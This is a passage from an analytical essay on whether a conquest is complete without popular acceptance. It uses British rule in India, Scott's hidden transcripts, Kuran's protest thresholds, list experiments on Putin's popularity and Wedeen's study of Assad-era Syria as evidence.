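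The total British population in India was also small. Open's *The colonial core of the steel frame* puts it at 31,000 in 1805, including 22,000 soldiers and 2,000 civil officials. By 1931 it was 168,000, of whom 60,000 served in the army or police and 4,000 in the civil administration. That year's census counted about 353 million people, or some 2,100 for every Briton.

Most of the soldiers were Indian. J. R. Seeley, a Cambridge historian, collected the figures in *The Expansion of England* (1883), a best-selling book based on his lectures:

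| Year | European soldiers | Indian soldiers | Indian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | 9,000 | 45,000 | 83% |
| 1808 | 25,000 | 130,000 | 84% |
| 1857 | 45,000 | 235,000 | 84% |
| About 1883 | 65,000 | 135,000 | 68% |

The Indian share of the army fell after 1857 because the British no longer trusted a force in which Indians outnumbered them five to one. The British also kept nearly all the artillery for themselves. Command was more British than the official officer counts suggest. In Hansard (1901), the record of Parliament's debates, the minister for India reports 1,836 British and 2,843 Indian commissioned officers in the Indian armies. But the Indians held a lower grade of commission, and the most senior of them ranked below the newest British lieutenant.

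In Sharp's terms, the British brought officers, engineers, guns and good credit, and got most of their soldiers, clerks and taxes from India. When General Scott expelled the Cherokees, he had nearly one armed man for every two of them. In about 1883, India had one British soldier for every 3,800 Indians, and one soldier of any nationality for every 1,250.

A small garrison may mean that people are content, or that they remember what happened to the last people who fought. The tiny number of British administrators is therefore not enough to show that their rule rested on neither military force nor terror, as The Spectator's *Servants who were masters* infers. *Britain in India* reports that Purnaiya, a minister of Mysore, said he feared the British power he could not see more than the power he could. The same book describes a clash in the early 1870s with the Kukas, a reforming Sikh sect,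 after which the authorities hanged 16 men and blew 49 from the mouths of cannon. The viceroy disowned this and dismissed the officer responsible, but people in the Punjab had seen that an officer could do it.

### Seeley: India conquered by an Indian army

Seeley was puzzled that Britain had conquered India with so little effort. When the conquest began, there were no more than twelve million English people, and they had other wars to fight. Yet their government did not tax them, borrow money or conscript anyone for it. At about the same time, Britain failed to keep control of three million colonists in America. Seeley thought superior English courage could not explain the conquest, since Indian soldiers had fought beside the English in every battle and fought just as well.

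Seeley concluded that India "can hardly be said to have been conquered at all by foreigners". He argued that conquest, in the proper sense, is something one state does to another, and no king of England had declared war on the Mughal emperor. Some traders in the ports had hired troops when Mughal authority collapsed after 1707, just as other adventurers were doing. Hyder Ali rose from the ranks to rule Mysore with far fewer advantages than the Company, which had money, a few forts, command of the sea and European drill that it could teach to Indian recruits. Seeley called the Company's rise an internal revolution. He said that if Parsi merchants from Bombay had hired the same soldiers and won the same battles, nobody would think of it as a foreign conquest.

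The Company's conquest of India depended on hiring Indians to fight Indians. Seeley asks us to imagine England invading France and recruiting enough Frenchmen to conquer it. That would be absurd if the French thought of France as their nation, but he believed Indians had no such feeling about India. They had lived under foreign dynasties for centuries and were used to obeying whoever held power. So he rejected the assumption that a government that doesn't rule by the people's will must rule against it, because in his view most Indians had no will in the matter.

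Seeley is convincing about where the soldiers and money came from. *On Colonialism and Empire* (2023) likewise describes how the British attracted allies from various levels of the existing empires, and denies that their domination of Bengal was certain from the start. But the soldiers' origin doesn't settle who conquered whom. British officers commanded the soldiers, and the Company decided where they fought and took the revenues they won. Seeley admitted that the practical result was a conquest by England. He also exaggerated the anarchy, since several of the states that succeeded the Mughals could tax their people effectively, and Bengal was worth having because of its revenue.

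Seeley was also not well placed to judge what Indians felt. Parry (2024), in *Critics of Empire*, points out that he never visited the empire and had apparently thought very little about it before the late 1870s. In Parry's reading, Seeley's book came out of his worries about Britain itself.

Still, Seeley made a prediction that we can check. He wrote that if Indians came to feel even weakly that they were a nation, and thought it shameful to help the foreigner, the empire would end almost from that day. This would happen even if they had no active wish to expel him and nobody mutinied, because the British would be unable to recruit an Indian army, and trying to hold the country without one would ruin them financially.

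### Robinson's collaborators

Ronald Robinson, a British historian of empire, built a general theory from the same facts in a 1972 essay. European states sent few men and little money to their colonies, so most of the power they used there had to come from local people. *Britain in India* quotes his view that such rule could work only if "alien power is translated into terms of indigenous political economy", which in practice meant that someone the villagers already obeyed had to tell them to pay taxes.

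Robinson thought British rule in India depended on two bargains. The British made the first with a chief, landlord or official, who supplied taxes, men or information in return for protection, office or trade. This collaborator had to keep a second bargain with his own followers. If the British demanded too much of him, his followers might desert him and he would be no use to anyone. He could therefore refuse some demands even though he was much the weaker party. The British could also drop one group of collaborators and take up another. Robinson held that an empire ended when its rulers ran out of groups willing to make the bargain.

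*Britain in India* cites a study by the historian R. F. Frykenberg of Guntur, a district on India's south-east coast, from 1788 to 1848. The study found that British power there would have been "magnificently helpless" without the knowledge and authority of local notables. The notables gained British patronage and the use of new courts, and the government knew little about what they were doing. In Hyderabad, the largest princely state in the south, the ruler agreed to work with the British on condition that they provided troops he could use against his Indian enemies.

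Guha could accept all of this without giving up his thesis, because he treats collaboration as part of subordination, not as a sign of hegemony. Indians ran most of the government, but that doesn't explain why they did so.

*The British Raj*, Masani's favourable assessment of British rule, says that local elites supported the British out of self-interest, because they offered stable government, secure property, the rule of law and a modern economy. A book extract in ThePrint also stresses that rich and powerful Indians were complicit from the start, and says that many of their descendants still enjoy the privileges their ancestors earned. If these accounts are right, the elites consented to British rule, but their tenants may not have.

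In *Cooperation and Empire*, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues treat coercion and cooperation as inseparable. When cooperation failed, colonial governments usually tried to enforce it violently. Their officials were also keen to collect testimonials of consent from local representatives, and often got them by coercion. But some people cooperated for reasons other than fear. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughals and the nawabs of Bengal, offered his services to the British in the 1770s while complaining that the Company's corruption was draining the province of its wealth. He seems to have approached the British because they now offered work in his profession, not because he was terrified of them or convinced by them.

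Robinson's theory therefore supports the claim that a ruler depends on his agents. It is much less useful for judging whether the population accepts him, and the three biggest revolts against the British are better evidence on that question.

### The revolt of 1857–58

In May 1857 soldiers of the Company's Bengal army mutinied at Meerut and marched to Delhi, where they adopted Bahadur Shah, the last Mughal, as their emperor. Most of the army's 139,000 or so Indian soldiers mutinied, deserted or were disarmed by officers who no longer trusted them. Many were farmers' sons from Avadh, a kingdom the Company had annexed the year before, and large numbers of landholders and peasants there also took up arms. There is no reliable count of the civilians who joined.

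By a common estimate, about 6,000 of the 40,000 Europeans in India died. Nobody counted the Indian dead. Estimates range from the low hundreds of thousands to 800,000, and the highest includes deaths from famine and disease. *Britain in India* describes one case in which 500 men of the 26th Native Infantry laid down their muskets and fled from Lahore, and a British commissioner had them all hunted down and killed.

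British authority collapsed across most of north India within weeks, so belief in it was evidently not holding the region together. Troops on their way to China turned round to help restore British control, and others came from Britain. But Indian soldiers were just as necessary, and most of the men who recaptured Delhi for the British in September were Indian. The armies of Bombay and Madras hardly mutinied. The Punjab supplied many recruits, although the British had conquered it only eight years earlier. Colonel Chesney, whom Seeley quotes, explained that Punjabis disliked the soldiers from the Ganges plain who had garrisoned their country, and were glad of a chance to fight them. Several important princes also stayed on the British side, and the governor-general, Lord Canning, called them "breakwaters" against the storm.

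The British restored their rule by force in 1857, but they could raise that force only because many Indians preferred them, for the time being, to some other Indians. People who hated a neighbour had reason enough to collaborate, whether or not they believed Britain had a right to govern.

Some evidence doesn't fit Seeley's view that the people as a whole watched the mutiny passively. Syed Ahmed Khan, a Muslim official of the Company, denied in 1858 that the revolt was the work of mutineers or plotters, and argued that the government and Indian society had stopped trusting each other. *Britain in India* also reports that Mark Cubbon, the commissioner of Mysore, hundreds of miles from the fighting, would not send in the names of Indians who had helped him. One informer had said his own wife would poison him if she found out. Some people were already ashamed to help the British, but the British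 could still recruit.

### Non-Cooperation, 1920–22

The revolt of 1857 was mostly an armed struggle. In 1920, at Gandhi's urging, Congress adopted a movement that put into practice his theory that British rule depended on Indian obedience. Indians were to return British titles and boycott the law courts, government schools, elections and foreign cloth, and later to stop paying taxes. Gandhi promised self-government within a year.

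Participation was enormous by earlier standards, though no single figure measures all of it. In 1921 about 600,000 workers took part in 396 strikes. The value of imported foreign cloth fell in a year from 1.02 billion rupees to 570 million. By January 1922 about 30,000 people were in prison, roughly one in ten thousand Indians.

But the people the government needed most, including the police, the army and the civil service, kept working. Only about two dozen of more than 5,000 title-holders had given up their titles by early 1921. Candidates stood for all but six of the 637 seats in the elections of November 1920, though many voters stayed at home. The government of the viceroy, Lord Reading, avoided mass arrests for most of 1921, partly because it did not want to alienate moderate Indians. It apparently tolerated bonfires of Lancashire cloth, but it was far less patient when anyone appealed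 to the troops. Two Muslim leaders, the brothers Mohamed and Shaukat Ali, went to prison that autumn after a conference at Karachi declared it religiously unlawful for Muslims to serve in the army.

The bloodiest fighting took place in Malabar, on the south-west coast, where Muslim tenants rose against the government and Hindu landlords in August 1921. Troops killed about 2,300 of them, by the official count. In February 1922, police at Chauri Chaura in the north fired on a crowd, which burned down their station and killed 22 policemen. Gandhi called off the campaign a week later, before the tax strike had begun. The government arrested him in March, and no great uprising followed.

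In these years British rule depended mostly on collaborators, with force in reserve. Belief in British rule had clearly weakened, since Gandhi, who had once recruited for the British army, now called the government satanic. Indians never withdrew the revenue or the soldiers, as Gandhi had in mind, so these years did not fully test his theory. But his decision to stop the campaign suggests a difficulty with it. People who can refuse to obey a government can also refuse to obey Gandhi, and a campaign large enough to paralyse the British may be too large for anyone to keep peaceful.

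### Quit India, 1942

By August 1942 Japan had taken Malaya, Singapore and Burma, and its army was on India's eastern border. On 8 August Congress demanded that the British leave at once, and the government arrested Gandhi and the other leaders the next morning. Without them the protests turned into a revolt. Crowds cut telegraph wires, tore up railway track and attacked police posts, above all in Bihar and the eastern United Provinces. Rebels set up their own governments in a few districts, and one in Satara, in the west, lasted until the end of the war.

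Lord Linlithgow, then viceroy, told Winston Churchill that the Quit India revolt of 1942 was "by far the most serious rebellion since that of 1857". Officials recorded damage to more than 300 railway stations and over 900 post offices. The government used more than 50 battalions against the revolt, and in places aircraft fired on crowds. By the end of 1943 the police had made more than 90,000 arrests. According to official figures, police and soldiers killed just over 1,000 people, while nationalist estimates range from 4,000 to 10,000. There is no reliable total for the number who took part.

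Force mattered more to the outcome than it had in 1922. The British had unusually many troops in the country because of the war, and very little wish to negotiate while it lasted. But the forces they relied on were still largely Indian, and only a little over 200 policemen deserted, nearly all of them in Bihar. The army grew from around 200,000 men in 1939 to about 2.5 million in 1945 without conscription. Many recruits were poor and wanted the pay, so their enlistment is little evidence that they supported British rule. The princes, most of the civil service, the Muslim League and the communists also stayed out of the revolt, for largely unrelated reasons.

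This counts heavily against Seeley's prediction. By 1942 millions of Indians felt they belonged to a nation and wanted the British to go. According to Seeley, recruitment should have stopped long before they felt this strongly, but the British were raising the largest volunteer army in the world. People can think a government shameful and still work for it, particularly if they have families to feed and others are working for it too.

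### Why Britain left in 1947

British rule ended five years after the British defeated the Quit India movement. One explanation is that Indians had never consented to it and finally made it unworkable. The central assembly elections in the winter of 1945–46 are good evidence that Indians did not consent by then. Congress won about nine-tenths of the votes in the non-Muslim constituencies, and the Muslim League won every seat reserved for Muslims. Few Indians could vote, but those who could were the propertied people on whom the British had always relied, and they did not support any party that wanted the British to stay.

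However, the lack of consent can't by itself explain why British rule ended in 1947. On Guha's account, consent had been missing since the eighteenth century, yet British rule survived in 1857, 1922 and 1942.

Debt is one possible reason British rule ended, though it explains why Britain wouldn't pay to hold India by force more easily than it explains why force had become necessary. Seeley had said that Britain held India with Indian troops paid with Indian money, but under a wartime agreement Britain paid for much of what Indian forces did abroad. India had owed Britain some £350 million before the war. By 1945 Britain owed India about £1.3 billion, and that December it had to borrow $3.75 billion from the United States. A government so short of money had good reason not to want to garrison a country of 400 million people. But the Netherlands was also exhausted, and it still fought to recover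 Indonesia until 1949. Britain itself fought a long war in Malaya, whose rubber and tin earned dollars.

Labour's election victory in July 1945 probably brought the end of British rule forward. Churchill detested the idea of giving up India, whereas the new prime minister, Clement Attlee, had long favoured Indian self-government. But Congress had already run most of the provincial governments from 1937 to 1939, and in 1942, when Britain needed Indian support against Japan, even Churchill's wartime cabinet had offered India dominion status after the war. By the time Attlee took office, British politicians were mainly arguing about when to hand over power, and to whom.

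The remaining explanation is that the British could no longer rely on India's armed forces. In late 1945 they tried three officers of the Indian National Army, which Indian prisoners of war and civilians had formed to fight alongside the Japanese. The officers became national heroes, and the commander-in-chief, Claude Auchinleck, cancelled their sentences of transportation for life, partly because he was concerned about opinion in the army.

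On 18 February 1946, sailors at a naval signals school in Bombay went on strike over bad food and racial abuse. Within days up to 20,000 sailors had joined them, on 78 ships and at 20 shore establishments. Crowds came out in support, and more than 200 civilians died in the fighting in Bombay. Congress and Muslim League leaders, who expected to inherit the navy soon, advised the sailors to surrender, and they did so on 23 February.

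The mutiny alarmed the British, but it can't have caused their decision to send three cabinet ministers to India to negotiate independence, as people often claim. Attlee announced the mission on 19 February, but the cabinet had agreed to it in January. According to a popular story, Attlee later said that Britain left because of disloyalty in the armed forces and that Gandhi's influence had been minimal. The evidence for this is weak, because the story comes from a Calcutta judge who wrote down in 1976 what he remembered of a private conversation twenty years earlier. The army, which mattered much more than the navy, mostly went on obeying orders until August 1947.

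British ministers had to consider what the army would do if Britain stayed. The Indian Civil Service had stopped taking British recruits during the war, and more than half its members were now Indian. Policemen and officials could see that their next employers would be Indian politicians. Lord Wavell, the viceroy, warned in 1946 that he could not expect to govern the whole country for more than about another eighteen months. From that August, killings between Hindus and Muslims made the warning more urgent. In March 1947 the cabinet minister Stafford Cripps told the House of Commons that Britain could stay only if it sent more officials and troops and was prepared to remain for at least fifteen to twenty years.

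Cripps's choice brings these explanations together. Because so few Indians wanted British rule for its own sake, the British needed either reliable collaborators or a great deal of force. The collaborators were preparing for another government, and Britain had neither the money nor the will to replace them with its own force. British rule might have survived a bad decade if Indians had strongly believed in it, as Gramsci would have expected. Even without their belief, Britain might have held on for at least some years if it had been as rich and determined as it was in 1858. Robinson's account fits the end of British rule best, provided we add that collaborators become scarce partly because they expect the ruler to leave.

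### What 190 years can tell us

How long rulers last can be quite separate from how widely people believe in their right to rule. British rule lasted 190 years from Plassey, which seems to count against using acceptance as the test of a complete conquest. Seeley pointed out that the Mughal empire was extensive for little more than a century. Yet in 1857 rebel soldiers turned to a Mughal who had no army and lived on a British pension, so his family evidently kept some of its authority after losing nearly all its power. The British held power for longer, but it is hard to imagine Indian rebels turning to a former viceroy decades after independence.

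However, the experiment lasted less than 190 years in much of India. The British ruled the Punjab for 98 years and Avadh for 91. They also faced no nationwide mass challenge until about 1919, and spent their last 27 years facing or expecting one. A defender of the concept of hegemony could say that the British did well while most Indians had no part in national politics, and badly afterwards. Gramsci thought the same about Piedmont and Yugoslavia, and it is a reasonable reading of India too.

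The Indian case is evidence against the strong claim that a conqueror can't complete a conquest or govern for generations without hegemony. It supports the weaker claim that a conqueror without hegemony has to keep buying, dividing or frightening people, and may be in trouble when he no longer can. It also supports the claim that he depends on his agents. It gives much less support to the idea that a ruler depends on everyone he rules, because the British survived every time the wider population turned against them but their agents did not.

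The dates below apply the tests to India as a whole. Individual provinces would have different dates, and two of the dates depend on which war is chosen. *An Indian Rupee of Queen Victoria's reign* treats 1818 as the end of half a century of wars against Indian powers, and after that year no Indian state could have replaced the British as the strongest power in the subcontinent. But the Sikh kingdom in the Punjab still had a formidable army, which the Company defeated only in 1849. As for the rulers, Scroll.in describes Canning reading out Queen Victoria's proclamation at Allahabad on 1 November 1858. It reassured the remaining princes that they would keep their thrones, and they in turn accepted the Crown as their superior.

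Whether and when Britain gained hegemony in India depends on what Indians thought. *Responses to Empire* warns that most writing on the subject looks back from the standpoint of Indian nationalism or of British self-justification. Guha argues that Britain never gained hegemony. He is probably right about the country as a whole, though less obviously right about English-educated Indians in the late nineteenth century.

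| Completion test | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Military victory | 1849 | The Company defeated the Sikhs, the last independent Indian power with an army that could seriously threaten it. Someone who asks only for supremacy over the other Indian states would choose 1818. |
| Submission of rival rulers | 1858 | The British exiled the last Mughal emperor, and the surviving princes accepted the Crown as their superior in return for their thrones. |
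| General acquiescence | 1859 | Canning declared peace in July. Local risings continued, but no organised resistance spread across much of the country until 1919. |
| Hegemony | Never | On Guha's reading, coercion outweighed persuasion until the British left in 1947. |

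## Whether acceptance can be told apart from fear

Historians can date Britain's defeat of the Sikhs, or the submission of the Indian princes, from treaties and dispatches. But few of the hundreds of millions of people under British rule left any record of what they thought of it, and many of those who did were speaking to an official. If frightened and contented people behave the same way, acceptance could be the right test of a complete conquest and still be useless, because nobody could tell which conquests had passed it.

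### Public deference in a Malaysian village

From 1978 to 1980, the American political scientist James C. Scott lived in a rice-farming community of 70 households in Kedah, Malaysia. His *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) describes how irrigation brought a second harvest each year and richer farmers began to hire combine harvesters, which deprived poor families of their wages from cutting and threshing rice. The poor stayed polite to these farmers, since they might need a loan or a day's work from them, but among themselves they called them misers and gave them rude nicknames. Somebody stole sacks of rice at night. Women who transplanted seedlings for a living tried to avoid working for farmers who used the machines, but they made excuses instead of announcing a boycott. Villagers also cheated on the Islamic tithe by declaring less land than they worked or handing over damp and dirty grain.

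A visitor who spent a week in the village might well have mistaken the absence of rebellion for acceptance by the poor. Scott thought historians made much the same mistake. Chatterjee (2022) recalls in *Struggles for Hegemony have not Ceased* that Scott accused the Subaltern Studies group of romanticising the rebel peasant. Scott said that open rebellion is extremely rare in farming societies, but that this doesn't mean peasants passively accept their position the rest of the time.

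Scott turned this into a general account in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). The public transcript is what the powerful and the weak say and do in front of each other, and the hidden transcript is what each side says out of the other's hearing. One of his examples is Aggy, an enslaved cook in the American South whose master had beaten her daughter. She kept quiet in front of him, but once he had gone she told the family's governess that a day was coming when white people's blood would run on the ground like a river. Rulers also have to perform. Scott cites George Orwell, who as a young police officer in Burma shot an elephant he didn't want to kill, because a large crowd expected it and he was afraid they would laugh.

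Scott distinguished two versions of "false consciousness", the theory that the weak accept their rulers' view of the world. In the thick version, people consent to the social order because they think it is just. In the thin version, they acquiesce because they think it is unavoidable, and they may still resent their rulers.

Scott rejected the thick version except in unusual conditions. People may come to believe in a hierarchy if they expect to rise in it, as young men do where elders rule, and captors may be able to remake the beliefs of prisoners they isolate and watch all day. He found the thin version more plausible but still mostly wrong. Serfs and slaves who had never known another kind of society could easily imagine theirs reversed. European popular prints showed mice chasing cats and an ox butchering the butcher, and prophets repeatedly promised that masters would one day serve.

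Scott was also suspicious of professions of loyalty. After the tsar freed Russia's serfs in 1861, some peasants refused to do what their landlords and local officials demanded, insisting that the tsar had really granted them far more than the published terms. Drawing on the historian Daniel Field, Scott suggested that devotion to the tsar gave peasants a fairly safe way to disobey everyone below him, though their behavior could easily be put down to naivety. If he was right, some of the warmest declarations of acceptance in the archives came from people who were in revolt.

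Scott shows convincingly that deference is poor evidence of consent. But the hidden transcript, his term for what subordinates say out of the hearing of the powerful, is also partly a performance, as he recognised. A labourer who praised the landlord in front of other labourers would soon have lost friends. Hidden transcripts also rarely reach an archive, and a historian who has learned from Scott to expect one may assume that it existed wherever the poor kept quiet, which is as much a guess as assuming that they were content.

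### Whose beliefs matter

The sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan S. Turner had reached a similar conclusion in *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), which examined whether ruling classes had ever held societies together by winning the people they ruled over to their beliefs. In medieval Europe, they argued, the Church's teaching on marriage and legitimate birth was most useful to landowners, who needed to pass their estates to an undisputed heir. Peasants often held beliefs sharply at odds with Church teaching, and the Church had few means of correcting them. Under early capitalism, many workers did not share their employers' outlook. Modern governments and companies can reach people far more effectively, through schools and broadcasting, but the sociologists thought that by then the ruling class no longer had a very coherent set of beliefs to transmit.

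They thought people mostly complied because they had to earn a living, which Marx had called the dull compulsion of economic relations. In their view, ruling ideas had mainly united the rulers themselves, which gives some support to Hume's remark about the sultan and his mamluks.

Political scientists often explain a government's survival by its legitimacy, meaning a widespread belief that it has the right to rule. In *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy* (2016), the political theorist Xavier Márquez argued that this explains very little. People may profess the belief because doing so is useful to them or because refusing is dangerous, and putting every motive for obedience under one heading hides the mechanisms that keep the government in place. Some subjects may sincerely revere their rulers, but his argument requires only that a regime can last without much of this reverence, or fall in spite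 of it.

The word "legitimacy" can also lead to a circular argument. An observer calls a regime legitimate because it has lasted thirty years, then says it lost legitimacy when it falls. Legitimacy can't explain either event, because he inferred it from them. To avoid this, he would have to measure belief separately from survival, before he knew the outcome.

A follower of Gramsci could accept nearly all of this evidence and still deny that it refutes Gramsci, who saw active consent as the most a ruling class could win and never supposed that every subject gave it. His notebooks describe a worker with two conceptions of the world, one implied by what he does alongside other workers and another absorbed uncritically from the past. The contradiction can leave him morally and politically passive, unable to decide or act. On this view, the grumbling that Scott overheard is normal under hegemony.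 People see that the landlord is greedy, but they can't picture a village without landlords, or can't believe that people like themselves could run one. The British theorist Steven Lukes similarly argued in 1974 that the most effective power may be the kind that keeps people from seeing any alternative.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that complaints prove the absence of hegemony. But resignation can have more than one cause. Villagers may be resigned because priests and schoolteachers have taught them that there will always be masters, in which case the rulers' ideas have had an effect. They may also be resigned because soldiers burned the next village when it rebelled. After 1858, people in northern India had reason to think this way without any persuasion. If the Gramscian counts both kinds of resignation as hegemony, he includes obedience from fear and loses Guha's distinction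 between persuasion and coercion. If he counts only the first, he has to show what caused the resignation, and he can't do that by pointing to a quiet village, since it would be quiet in either case.

Gramsci thought that a subordinate group shows its own conception of the world in action, occasionally and in flashes, when it moves together as a whole. So one could try to tell acceptance from fear by watching what people do when the pressure on them lifts. But their behavior is hard to interpret, because each person's choice depends on what others do.

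### Kuran's ten people

In *Sparks and Prairie Fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) worked out how quickly open opposition can grow when people are watching one another. He observed that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition seems weak, and he called this preference falsification. Hiding their opinion is unpleasant, but voicing it may lose them a job or worse, and the danger usually falls as more people speak out. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of the population that must already oppose the government openly before she will join in. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had used thresholds in the same way to explain riots, with instigators at 0 per cent and respectable citizens at 80 or 90.

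Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), an article on the fall of communism in eastern Europe, illustrates the idea with a society of ten people. Only the second person's threshold differs between the two rows.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold before (%) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Threshold after (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

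In the first row, person 1 protests whatever anyone else does, so 10 per cent of the society is protesting. Everyone else will join only after seeing at least 20 per cent protest, so they all stay at home.

Suppose person 2 has an unpleasant encounter at a government ministry, and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. The one person already protesting is now enough to bring her out. Two people are then protesting, which is 20 per cent, so person 3 joins them. That makes 30 per cent, which brings out person 4, and each new arrival brings out the next until person 9 joins the eight already there. Person 10 never joins. The number of protesters has gone from one to nine, although eight of the nine would have described their thresholds in the same way the day before.

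An observer who looked at this society before the change would have seen one malcontent and nine quiet people. He would have seen the same thing if the other nine had adored the government and had thresholds of 100. So the quiet told him nothing about whether the nine accepted their rulers. (It did tell him that no chain reaction was ready to start that morning, which is useful to know but much less interesting.)

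Even a good estimate of the average threshold wouldn't have helped him much. Person 2's bad day lowers the average only from 47 to 46 per cent. If person 3's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same bad day would have produced two protesters, and the average would have been 47. And if all ten people had thresholds of 10, nobody would protest, because nobody would go first, even though each of them would be ready to join a single other protester.

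Mass protest can be as misleading about people's private views as the earlier quiet was. Person 9 joined when four-fifths of the society was already in the street, and by then staying at home may have been riskier. Kuran points out that people who liked the old regime start to hide it and claim to have opposed the regime for years. So we can't conclude from nine protesters that nine people had been obeying out of fear. A threshold depends on both what someone thinks of the government and what she stands to lose, so a threshold of 50 might belong to a mild supporter or to a bitter opponent with small children to protect.

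Kuran's account fits eastern Europe in 1989 well. He had a question added to a survey of East Germans between 17 February and 15 March 1990, a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, asking whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Although their own decisions had made the revolution, some 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5 per cent said without qualification that they had expected it. Communist governments also took care to keep their subjects from learning what others thought. Czechoslovakia polled its citizens, but every issue of the official bulletin of results carried a reminder to researchers that it was not meant for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

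The model is too flexible, since some list of thresholds will fit any revolution after it has happened, and this is a reason not to treat 1989 as proof. Kuran and Romero (2019), in *The Logic of Revolutions*, accept that the main things behind a person's decision to join a protest can't be observed, which is why revolutions usually can't be foreseen. But anyone who wants to use acceptance to test whether a takeover is complete needs this information while the country is still quiet.

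### Asking Russians about Putin

Survey researchers have tried to tell acceptance from fear by making it safe to answer truthfully. Polls by the Levada Center, a respected Russian firm, have long shown very high approval of Vladimir Putin, and IStories (2024) put it at 85 to 87 per cent that year. Russians who disapprove might reasonably hesitate to tell an interviewer. In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) therefore used a list experiment, which lets people express support or opposition without revealing it to the interviewer.

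In January 2015, researchers randomly divided a national sample of about 1,600 Russians into two groups. Interviewers showed the first group the names of three politicians, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, and asked only how many of them they supported. The second group saw the same three names and Putin's. Someone in that group who answered "two" did not reveal whether Putin was one of them. Because the groups were chosen at random, the difference between their averages gives an estimate of Putin's support. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92, a difference of 0.81, so about 81 per cent supported Putin. When interviewers asked directly, 86 per cent said they did. The gap was within the margin of error, and a list of dead leaders (Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin) gave nearly the same result, so Putin's popularity appeared to be mostly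 real.

The method later worked less well. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, 2023) repeated the experiments between November 2020 and June 2022 and found gaps of 9 to 23 percentage points in the first year of that period. Taken at face value, the gaps meant that many Russians were now lying to pollsters and that Putin's real support in 2021 was below half.

Fortunately, the researchers had also run the experiment with politicians whom Russians had no obvious reason to fear discussing, such as Fidel Castro.

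| Survey | Politician | Support when asked directly | Support according to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Putin (January) | 86% | 79–81% |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% |

Some or all of the gap between Putin's support in direct questions and in list experiments may have nothing to do with fear. People tend to undercount when a list gets longer, which is called artificial deflation. This probably explains why Brezhnev's support was 22 points lower in the list experiment than in direct questions in June 2021, when he had been dead for almost forty years. It is also a likelier explanation for Castro's gap than a fifth of Russians being secretly hostile to him and afraid to admit it.

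The results for Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the government had just imprisoned, suggest the same thing. Support for him was surely risky to admit, so the lists should have shown more of it than direct questions did, but both showed roughly 20 per cent. If lists understate everyone's support, more people supported Navalny than dared to say so.

Frye and colleagues judged that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, but they didn't claim to have proved it. They could not rule out that the error differs from one politician to another, in which case their lists can't establish anybody's popularity. When they replaced the politicians on the list with harmless statements about newspapers and income, the gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. Other researchers, working with online samples, found an error in the opposite direction. Only 43 to 54 per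 cent of the people approached for the later surveys cooperated, and the list method, though it can protect people who answer, can't measure the views of those who refuse.

Even a perfect list experiment would remove only the fear of the interviewer. It wouldn't show why people support the leader, and some of their reasons may depend on other people's fear. In a separate set of experiments in Russia, Noah Buckley and colleagues changed what people believed about Putin's popularity and found that their own support for him changed too. List experiments indicated that the change was genuine. So if fear keeps critics quiet, the leader looks popular, and some people sincerely come to support him as a result. Because their acceptance is real but also partly a product of fear, no survey could sort them neatly into those who consent and those who are only afraid.

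### Acting "as if" in Syria

Hafez al-Assad took power in Syria in 1970, and his government required people to praise him in terms that almost nobody could have believed. Official statements called him the country's premier pharmacist. Lisa Wedeen, a political scientist who did research in Syria in the late 1980s and the 1990s, argued in *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999) that the purpose of this praise did not depend on belief. Syrians acted "as if" they revered Assad by carrying his picture in parades and repeating the slogans, and many of them told jokes about him at home.

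She heard a story about a young soldier whom she calls M. An officer ordered the men of his unit to describe their dreams from the night before. They understood what he wanted. One said he had seen the leader's image in the sky and climbed ladders of fire to kiss it, and others described similar dreams. When M.'s turn came, he told the officer that he had seen his own mother, as a prostitute, in the officer's bedroom. The others beat him on the officer's orders, and the army discharged him.

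Neither the soldiers who gave the right answers nor the officer had to believe them. According to Wedeen, the performance worked as a means of control *because* it was absurd. Each man showed that he would say anything and saw that the others would too. This made him an accomplice and gave him less reason to expect support if he refused. The government also needed less violence, since people who censor themselves require fewer police. In Scott's terms, the state wrote the public transcript and did not much care about the hidden one. In Kuran's terms, it kept everyone expecting almost no open opposition.

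Wedeen's account makes it very hard to treat public reverence as evidence of acceptance, but the rituals were not the only thing keeping Assad in power. In 1982 his forces put down an Islamist uprising in Hama, destroying much of the city and killing thousands of people, perhaps tens of thousands. Many Syrians had jobs in the state or the army, or belonged to minorities that feared what would replace him. When he died in 2000, his son Bashar took over without serious resistance.

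In 2011 large numbers of Syrians stopped acting as if they revered their president, Bashar al-Assad. The government fired on protesters, and the uprising became a civil war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Assad stayed in power with help from Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and, from 2015, the Russian air force. By 2020 he again held most of the large cities, and many observers thought he had won. Arab governments that had shunned him began to receive him.

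On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. They took Aleppo within three days and Hama on 5 December. Assad ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers, but much of his army was already taking off its uniforms and going home. The rebels entered Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Moscow, ending his family's 54-year rule.

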